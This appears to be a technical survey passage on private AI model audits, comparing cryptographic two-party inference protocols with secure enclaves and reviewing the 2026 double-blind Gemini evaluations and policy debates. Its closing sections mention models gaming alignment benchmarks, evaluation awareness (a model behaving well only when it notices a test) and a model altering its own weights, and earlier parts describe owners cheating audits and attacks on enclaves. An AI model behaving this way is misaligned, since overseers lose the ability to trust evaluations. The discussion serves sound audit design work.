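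SIMC 2.0 shrinks the circuit further by using it only to compute the sign of the hidden number and doing the multiplication outside it. A ReLU then takes 161 AND gates instead of 249, and 9.21 kilobytes of traffic instead of 11.92. This traffic is still more than 20 times what CrypTFlow2 needs for a 32-bit ReLU without tags. SIMC 2.0 also needs far fewer rotations in the linear layers, which accounts for most of the time saved. The figures below are for one small CIFAR-10 photograph over a wide-area network.

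| Network | SIMC | SIMC 2.0 | SIMC traffic | SIMC 2.0 traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 118 s | 66 s | 4.3 GB | 3.0 GB |
| ResNet-50 | 684 s | 296 s | 29.5 GB | 21.0 GB |
| ResNet-152 | 1,780 s | 685 s | 64.3 GB | 46.3 GB |

A test of 5,000 such photographs on ResNet-152 would take 40 days and 231 terabytes with SIMC 2.0.

*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaces the garbled circuits with function secret sharing, so someone has to supply both parties with keys beforehand, as in SIGMA. In the linear layers, it uses CKKS's complex numbers, as EncFormer does. It puts each value in the real part and its tag in the imaginary part, so one encrypted multiplication handles both. On MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, CRISP took a total of 39 seconds per image, with 0.21 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 67 seconds and 6.3 gigabytes for SIMC. Gazelle, which doesn't use tags, took 13 seconds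 for the same network on different machines.

CRISP uses numbers that wrap around at a power of two instead of a prime, which makes it easier to alter a hidden value without changing its tag. For example, if numbers wrap around at 100 and the key is even, adding 50 to a hidden value leaves the tag unchanged, because 50 times any even number ends in 00. An auditor who tried this would escape detection half the time. Computing with extra bits reduces this risk, as each extra bit halves the auditor's chance of escaping detection.

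Fang and colleagues also warn against combining SIMC with certain shortcuts for garbled circuits, such as reusing a circuit for several inputs. Reuse may let the auditor learn the values going into and out of an activation layer. In an experiment with such values, Fang's team recovered the weights of a fully connected layer almost exactly.

All four protocols assume that the owner follows the rules. Lehmkuhl and colleagues had in mind a single established company serving many clients, who can easily stay anonymous. An audit is closer to the reverse, because the auditor is often a known organisation under contract and the owner has a strong reason to cheat.

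### An owner who alters the score

In the earlier example of a five-item test, the owner's shares of the results added up to 8 and the auditor's to 95, which meant three correct answers. If the owner announces 9 instead of 8, the total becomes four, and the accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. On a test of 5,000 items, adding 500 to the owner's sum would raise the accuracy by ten percentage points. The auditor can't detect this because it sees only the total. Revealing only the total protects the owner's weights best, but it also makes the result easiest for the owner to falsify.

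An auditor who sees each prediction is much harder to fool. The owner doesn't know the questions or the labels, so random changes to the answers would mostly turn right ones into wrong ones. The parties could get much of this protection without revealing the predictions by using a protocol with malicious security for the scoring alone. Comparing answers with labels and counting the matches takes very little work compared with running the model, so the extra computation should be manageable. The owner could still change a prediction before the scoring begins, but without knowing the question or the label.

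General protocols can protect both sides throughout the computation, but they are much slower. Srinivasan and colleagues ran one of them, Overdrive, on MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network. Overdrive's preprocessing took about 21 times as long as Muse's, and its online phase took about 8.6 times as long.

Even such a protocol accepts whatever weights the owner enters. The auditor would notice a larger network, but the owner can enter one version of a network and sell another of the same size. The version entered could have extra training on exam questions, or be unusually cautious for a safety test.

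### Hiding duplicates among the test items

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) checks the owner's work without tags. The auditor makes several copies of every test item, adds some public items with known answers, and shuffles them all. The parties then run an ordinary semi-honest protocol on each item. The auditor rejects the results if two copies of an item get different answers, or if the model's accuracy on the public items is too low.

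To slip a wrong answer past this check, the owner has to give the same wrong answer to every copy of an item and leave everything else alone. Suppose the auditor has two test items, makes two copies of each and adds two public items. The owner sees six hidden inputs and can choose two of them in 15 ways. Only two of these choices are matching copies, so the owner succeeds with a probability of 2/15, or 13%. In general, with R test items, B copies of each and T public items, where T is at least B, the chance of cheating undetected is at most

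R / C(RB + T, B),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Dong and colleagues aim for at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. For a test of 5,000 items with 100 public ones, four copies are enough. The chance is then

5,000 / C(20,100, 4) ≈ 7 · 10⁻¹³.

Larger tests need fewer copies per item, because each copy is harder to pick out among more inputs. A test of eight items needs eight copies of each, while a test of half a million items needs three.

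Fusion takes about four times as much time and communication as the underlying protocol. Dong and colleagues ran ResNet-50 with Cheetah as that protocol, on 512 test items with five copies of each. One test item took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 gibibytes over a wide-area network, compared with 10.2 minutes and 26.7 gibibytes for CrypTFlow2 without a check. Fusion compares well here only because Cheetah is so much more efficient than CrypTFlow2. At the same speed, a test of 5,000 items would take 23 days and 42 terabytes with the check, and six days and 10.5 terabytes without it.

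On 1,845 speech samples and a four-layer network, Fusion was 48 times as fast as LevioSA, a protocol with malicious security, and used 1/31 of the traffic, even though Fusion ran the network 9,325 times.

For an audit, though, the check guards against the wrong kind of cheating. Dong and colleagues worry about a company that saves money by giving patients answers from a poor model, but an auditor has labels for every item and would notice a poor model anyway. The owner has more to gain from entering a better model than the one it sells, and such a model passes both checks. It may do especially well on the public items, since the owner could have trained it on them.

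Fusion also requires the auditor to see every prediction. Dong and colleagues suggest making the model harder to copy by altering its activation layer, which changes its output probabilities. This lowered a stolen copy's accuracy by up to 42.7% and the model's own accuracy by 1.75%. With this alteration, the auditor would again be testing a different model.

An honest owner could also fail the check, because Cheetah's random rounding errors might give two copies of an image different labels. CrypTFlow2 avoids this problem by rounding exactly.

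Fusion assumes that the auditor follows the protocol, so it doesn't protect against the share-shifting attack. Running it on top of SIMC 2.0 might protect both sides, but Fusion's security proof doesn't cover a dishonest auditor. For a large test, the combination would use roughly four times the resources of SIMC 2.0 alone.

### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network that Xu, Fang or Dong and their colleagues report running is ResNet-152, which has about 60 million parameters. LLaMA-7B has more than 100 times as many. Another obstacle besides size is that Muse supports only image networks with ReLUs, so a transformer would need tagged versions of softmax, GELU and layer normalisation. Fang and colleagues observe that almost every step of CrypTFlow2's comparison protocol would need extra tags. BumbleBee uses similar comparisons for its activation functions.

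Fusion could in principle run on top of BumbleBee today, since it only repeats the underlying protocol. Running LLaMA-7B this way on 5,000 prompts of eight tokens would take 111 days and 126 terabytes of communication on one pair of machines. Fusion would protect the result against a model owner who computes incorrectly, but not against one who enters different weights.

### Checking hidden weights against a commitment

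If the owner has published a commitment to its weights, the protocol can check the weights the owner enters against that commitment without revealing them. One way is to commit with a hash function such as SHA-3 and recompute the hash inside the protocol, but hash functions consist largely of nonlinear operations, which take more resources than linear ones.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system that uses a much more efficient test. Arc treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, so the weights 2, 3 and 6 become 2B + 3B² + 6B³. The owner commits to this polynomial. Only then do the parties draw a random value for B, say 5. At B = 5 the polynomial equals 835, which becomes 27 in arithmetic that wraps around at 101.

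The parties calculate the same sum from their shares of the weights the owner entered. The powers of 5 are public, so each party can multiply and add its own shares without sending anything. If the owner entered 7 in place of 6, the result is 51 instead of 27. The owner must then prove that the polynomial in its commitment gives 51 at B = 5, which it can't do.

Two different polynomials with three coefficients like these can agree at no more than three of the 101 points, so a cheating owner goes undetected at most 3% of the time. Arc uses a prime with about 250 bits, which makes the chance negligible even for billions of weights. The revealed number would leak a little information about the weights, so the owner adds a random mask and commits to the mask too.

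Lycklama and colleagues report that their check is up to 10,000 times as fast as earlier methods and that its commitments are up to a million times smaller. The commitment is the same size however large the model is, but creating it requires as many public parameters as the model has weights. At 48 bytes each, the parameters for a model with 7 billion weights would take up about 340 gigabytes. The parties can reuse them in later audits.

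Arc also identifies the party responsible when an audit fails. Without this, an owner who expected a bad score could break off the protocol and blame the auditor.

### The model that users get

With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner instead runs the model on its own computers and proves that an answer came from the committed weights, without revealing them. Dong and colleagues object that existing proof systems hide either the model or the input, but not both. Running the model unencrypted would require the owner to have the test question, which it isn't allowed to see.

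Such proofs are still useful for a test the auditor is willing to use only once. The owner first publishes a commitment to its model, the auditor then reveals the questions, and the owner returns the answers with proofs. The owner can't train the committed model on the questions because it hadn't seen them yet, but the auditor needs a new test for the next model.

Neither a commitment nor a proof shows that customers get the committed model. A company could commit to one set of weights, pass the audit and then put another set behind its API. Arc partly fixes this by giving customers a signed receipt with each prediction. The receipt contains the commitment to the model, and if that commitment matches the one from the audit, the prediction came from the audited model. But to produce each receipt, the company has to run the model under secure computation or prove that it ran the model correctly,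 and an ordinary API does neither.

The auditor can run a check that takes less computation by sending some questions to the public product, hiding the same questions among the test items, and comparing the answers. The auditor must see the individual answers to these questions, but not to the secret ones. If the audited model and the public product disagree on 2% of such questions, 100 questions have an 87% chance of revealing at least one difference.

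A difference in answers doesn't prove that the company switched models, since the product may sample words at random, add hidden instructions to each question or filter its answers. The protocol's fixed-point arithmetic can also occasionally change an answer. The auditor would have to agree beforehand with the owner on how many differences to accept, and repeat the comparison after the audit, because the company can replace the model at any time.

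## The double-blind tests of Gemini and the case for private audits

On 27 August 2026 Google announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its models without receiving the weights, using prompts that Google couldn't read. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, ran the first test, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap version of Gemini.

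The testers used a secure enclave rather than two-party inference. They sent their prompts, and Google sent the model's weights, to the enclave on a machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, where the model ran on readable data. This is far faster than any of the cryptographic protocols, but both sides had to trust the chip makers and the software inside the enclave, and the testers also had to trust Google in several ways.

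### Encrypted memory and signed software

An enclave replaces the referee whom both sides trust. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a random key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes the process in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The processor works on unencrypted data and encrypts the results before writing them back to memory. Multiplying two numbers therefore takes one ordinary multiplication, while an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops.

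Encrypted memory is of little use if the program inside the enclave sends the prompts to the model's owner. The auditor therefore needs proof, called attestation, of which software is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

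The chip signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the software. In a toy version, the firmware, the operating system and the application are the numbers 412, 87 and 530. The chip starts from zero and, for each number in turn, multiplies the running value by 31, adds the number and keeps the last three digits. This gives 412, then 859, then 159, which is the hash. If someone changes the operating system from 87 to 88, the hash becomes 190. Real hashes are much longer, and nobody knows a practical way to find two programs with the same hash.

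The auditor sends the enclave a random number, say 74, and the chip signs a report containing 74 and 159. An old report would contain a different random number, so nobody can reuse it. The report also contains a new public key, which the auditor uses to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave.

The auditor still has to find out which software the hash 159 stands for. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that compiling the code always produces exactly the same file, the auditor can build the software and calculate the hash independently. Outsiders can run the same check, and a single one who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

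Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Gemini tests, that an administrator who could log in remotely might change the code after the chip has signed the hash, so the software inside an enclave has to block remote logins. They also speculate that attestation could help contain a dangerous model, because if the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the chip takes the hashes they describe while the software loads, so a later change in memory wouldn't affect them. Catching such a change would require further checks during the run.

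### Seven steps to a double-blind test

Enclaves were meant to protect one customer from a cloud company. A double-blind test puts two customers in the same enclave, and they also need protection from each other. If neither had secret code, both could read the program, check its hash and upload their data. But the code that runs a commercial model is often a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers.

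Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as the matrix operations in PyTorch, a public machine-learning library. Code that can only add and multiply matrices can't send a prompt over the network. The list for the evaluator's code must be stricter, because a function could copy weights into the test results without network access.

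PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the procedure:

1. The owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator prepares the prompts and the scoring code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks for the signed hash and checks it.
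4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real files and code, blacked out where necessary.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whichever party, or parties, they chose beforehand.

### What AVERI and Singapore tested

AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which were designed to elicit help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute wrote its own prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither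 the prompts nor the responses.

In the actual test, AVERI decrypted the individual responses and its staff graded them, although a diagram in the technical report shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator. Having staff read the responses was sensible for such a test, since someone has to judge whether an answer would help a person build a weapon. It also posed little risk to Google, because anyone can already buy answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The owner of an unreleased model would have more to lose, since an evaluator could use the responses to train an imitation.

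An enclave could avoid this problem by running a second model to grade the answers, at close to normal speed, and then releasing a single score. This is much harder with two-party inference. People could check a small sample of the grades, as with any automatic grader.

Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so readers can judge the procedure but not how safe Gemini is. They also omit the number of prompts and the running time. They put the enclave's overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from an NVIDIA article, not from the Gemini runs. The authors work for Google, OpenMined and the organisations that took part in the tests, so an independent account of the pilot would be useful.

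The paper also doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. Google streamed the weights in after the enclave had started, and a hash of the software doesn't identify them. A published commitment to the weights would have closed part of this gap, and the enclave could have checked it with an ordinary hash in seconds. AVERI could also have sent some expendable prompts to Google's public API and compared the answers with the enclave's.

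### Google's part in the chain of trust

According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. That assumption is reasonable when the user is a bank renting a server, but in the Gemini tests the cloud provider, Google, was also the company under test. Intel supplied the processor, whose TDX technology encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA supplied the GPU, but Google supplied almost everything else.

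The paper admits three weaknesses. The first is that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran Gemini, and the approved list didn't cover all of it either, because rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. But an enclave protects code whether or not the code is safe. If a hidden component had copied prompts into a log and found a way to send them out, the chip would still have signed a correct hash of that component.

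Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the operating system, Confidential Space. Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has checked the build process. But Google's private signing keys go into each build, so an outsider who compiles the same source gets a different file. In the toy example, AVERI could see that the chip reported 159 and that Google listed 159 as correct, but it couldn't calculate 159 from the source.

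Finally, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI would ideally have checked Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures with its own software.

Even with these weaknesses, the arrangement is better than sending the prompts through an API. The prompts are much less likely to end up in training data by accident, because Google built the machine that holds them to prevent leaks. A deliberate leak by Google would be harder to rule out. That risk matters more in an audit that could keep a product off the market than in a friendly pilot.

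Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would remove some of Google's roles, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data center, and the hidden parts of its code would remain a problem.

### Attacks on enclaves

The machine's location matters because enclaves protect poorly against people who can open the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory chips. The parts cost less than $1,000, and the attack works on current server processors from Intel and AMD, including Intel chips with TDX.

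It exploits a shortcut in the memory encryption. To save time, the processor always encrypts a given value at a given address the same way. Suppose one memory cell shows the ciphertext 4417 whenever it holds a 0 and 9052 whenever it holds a 1. Someone who records the cell while the processor works through a secret key, bit by bit, can read off the key without breaking the encryption.

The researchers recovered keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report that gives the hash 159 for any software, even on a machine with no memory encryption. The report would pass the auditor's checks, and the auditor would then send its prompts to a machine where the attacker can read them.

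Intel and AMD responded that their enclaves are not designed to stop physical attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes physical attacks, as well as side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use. It further excludes vulnerable inference code, programs that log the data they process, and anyone who compromises the attestation service. The exclusions for inference code and the attestation service correspond to weaknesses that Trask and colleagues admit.

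Nothing suggests that Google tampered with its own servers. Large data centres have guards and cameras, but the guards work for the data centre's owner, so the evaluator still has to trust that owner. If the evaluator housed the machine instead, the owner of the weights would bear the risk.

Attackers have more often targeted the software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that in November 2026 intruders broke into two companies that sell AI inference in enclaves. At one, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked as designed, but a flaw in the program inside the enclave let the attacker run code there.

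### From GPT-2 to 744 billion parameters

The Gemini tests grew out of a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that Anthropic provided an open-source model, GPT-2, as a stand-in for its own. The test data was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, which the institute hosted. The rehearsal used an H100 enclave and PySyft, as the Gemini tests later did. The model and the questions were both public, so neither side risked exposing a secret. The partners learned from the rehearsal which security features they still needed.

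Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has a more ambitious design that would let an auditor look inside a model while it runs. The auditor could record the model's activations (the numbers that pass between layers), alter them to see how the answers change, and track which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests of this idea on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in the result.

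They report that the enclave made these inspections 33 to 38% slower. The times below appear to come from a smaller model, which they don't name, and the last column gives the figures for GLM-5.1.

| Setup | No enclave | Enclave | Added time | Added time, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 7% |
| Step by step | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | not given |
| Step by step, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33% |

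An enclave slows traffic between the CPU and the GPU because they have to encrypt it, but calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. Normally, the CPU records the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and later replays them all with one command, so there is little traffic to encrypt. The inspection tool has to run its own small program after each layer, and a replay would skip that program. The CPU therefore sends every instruction separately, and encryption delays each one.

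The percentages understate how much inspection slows the model. Without an enclave, running step by step with the tool takes 3.5 times as long as normal running, and the enclave raises this to 4.9 times. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could avoid much of the slowdown by running only the inspected layers step by step. Even without that change, the slowdown is small compared with that of any of the cryptographic protocols.

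Letting an auditor look inside the model can leak its weights, and the enclave can't prevent this by itself. An auditor who gets both the inputs and the outputs of a linear layer can solve for its weights, a flaw that MiniONN removed from the earliest protocols. A layer with 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 suitable input-output pairs. Each token provides one pair, so 32 prompts of 128 tokens might be enough. Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave, and for this kind of audit the strictness of those rules matters as much as the encryption.

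### Enclaves and two-party inference compared

| | Secure enclave | Two-party inference |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | about 1 to 11% in normal running | 73 to 1,461 times with SIGMA |
| Largest model in the reported tests | 744 billion parameters | 7 billion without a dealer, 13 billion with one |
| Whom to trust | chip makers, the machine's host, the authors of the software | usually the other party to follow the protocol, and sometimes a dealer |
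| Architecture | can stay partly hidden | known to both sides |
| Altered results | attestation can prevent them if both sides know the code | need malicious security, which takes much more work |

Enclaves are much faster than BumbleBee. An enclave slowed Llama2-7B by about 1% in Rajore and colleagues' tests, while BumbleBee took eight minutes per token for a model of that size. If BumbleBee's time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would take about 14 hours per token for a model as large as GLM-5.1.

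Two-party inference requires less trust than an enclave, and faster hardware won't change that. The auditor runs its own copy of a public protocol on its own computer, and its prompts leave that computer only as masked or encrypted numbers. It doesn't have to inspect the owner's code, because that code never handles a readable prompt. With an enclave, the auditor hands over readable prompts and depends on every layer of software around them. If the enclave fails, the whole test and all the weights may leak at once.

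Most of the faster two-party protocols assume that both sides follow the rules, while an enclave can enforce the rules with almost no extra computation. Once both sides have approved the program, neither can change it to add 500 correct answers to the total, because the change would alter the program's hash. Cryptographic protocols need tags, proofs or repeated runs to give the same protection. With either method, an owner can still enter weights from a model other than the one it sells.

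Enclaves are less suited to hiding a model's architecture than they first appear. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that owners may consider even the size of the weights sensitive. ANSSI points out that an enclave doesn't automatically keep code confidential, because the processor needs unencrypted code to start. The owner can start with a small public program that loads the secret code from encrypted storage, but then the auditor can't inspect the secret code. Google's uninspected components are an example of this trade-off. Lists of approved parts reduce the problem, but only if the owner has built its model from those parts, and they don't hide the size of the machine or the time per answer.

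Very large models are a problem for enclaves too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100, while GLM-5.1 needed eight GPUs. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models with trillions of parameters to need clusters of many machines joined by encrypted connections. They name such clusters as their next step, along with software that masks the model's internal structure.

An auditor with a very sensitive test could use both methods. A few hundred questions with one-letter answers might go through a two-party protocol on a small model, while longer tests and larger models run in an enclave. Of the two methods, only the enclave can complete a test on a model close to the size of today's leading ones.

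### What laws and standards ask for

Some researchers treat technical privacy as a requirement. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if both the model owner and the evaluator can protect their secrets, and that current methods neglect the evaluator's side. If evaluators can't keep their work private, others may find it hard to trust their independence or results. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves, observes that audits still rely on contracts or manual processes, even though several regulations and policy initiatives have called for them.

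European rules are much looser. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They add that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Fortune (2026) reported in January that under the code, companies whose models could pose systemic risks should give evaluators free access, but that the Act itself doesn't explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures. An ordinary API account or an enclave might count as appropriate access, so the access rule permits cryptographic privacy but doesn't require it.

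In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomes the bill because it would create a market for independent verification, with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. These verifiers could use enclaves, but they could also sign ordinary confidentiality agreements.

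AVERI, the institute founded by former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, has an auditing proposal that doesn't depend on one technology either. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, its scheme grades audits by the assurance they provide, from limited to very high, and auditors get more access at each level. AVERI wants that access to be deep and secure, which an enclave or a supervised room at the company's office can help provide.

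The French government agency ANSSI gives cloud providers guidance on building enclave products and warns customers about the remaining risks, but it doesn't require auditors to use the technology. The US agency NIST has launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with three image-analysis tasks. NIST keeps the data in an isolated environment and acts as the trusted referee, so the arrangement doesn't depend on cryptography between the two sides.

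### Access and evidence

In September 2026 the debate moved from testing models to placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The more than 100 signatories of an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), want evaluators to keep full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the company, and to take no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to publish their methods and the terms of their access, and companies to admit several organisations. These conditions can be met with or without cryptography. They also allow a secret benchmark, as long as the evaluator withholds only the questions and publishes how it wrote and graded them.

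On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Double-blind tests serve a narrower purpose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. A company may already be using a dangerous model internally before it has a final version to put in an enclave. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which no set of hidden prompts can test. For example, the company's monitoring may not cover every use of the model.

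Apollo Research makes these points to argue for deeper access, but more access doesn't guarantee useful findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection and discusses how to ensure that the access promised by companies produces useful results. The objection also applies to double-blind tests, because an enclave can help to show that a certain program ran on certain prompts, but someone still has to explain why the answers are evidence about the risk being tested.

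In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits for the most serious AI risks before the science can support them. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

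Secret prompts help with part of this problem, because a company can't train a model on prompts it has never seen, though it can still train on similar ones. The model itself still reads every prompt and may recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo Research lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of final-version testing. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, a double-blind audit will correctly record the good behaviour, but the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model also behaves well outside tests.

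Hidden tests are still useful despite this, and they work best when the answers are direct evidence of what the auditor wants to know. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent in reply to an unseen prompt has failed, whatever its makers intended. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the model might have answered if the prompt had been worded differently.

### Contracts and code review

The Gemini tests don't yet show that secure computation would spare hospitals weeks or months of legal work, as Soin and colleagues hoped. Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing overhead as the main bottleneck for double-blind tests, but they don't report how many hours the agreements or the review took. Their conclusion applies to enclaves, but computation and network traffic still limit two-party inference on large models.

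Lawyers can reuse a contract for the next audit with few changes, but a code review is harder to reuse because it covers only the version with the matching hash. Miller describes how teemoon, a company that makes an app for one of the two breached enclave providers, reviewed dozens of that provider's software images from July 2026 onwards. Teemoon flagged that some internal controls needed no password, but missed the two other flaws that an attacker combined with this one. In another case, the volunteers who wrote four reviews of the same code all overlooked a weakness in the encryption of the answers. Miller, who wrote one of the four reviews, knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software.

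Trask and colleagues want to automate most of the checking, so that an evaluator would eventually see something like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website. This would require model owners to build their inference code from parts that outsiders have already reviewed, which Google found too difficult for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
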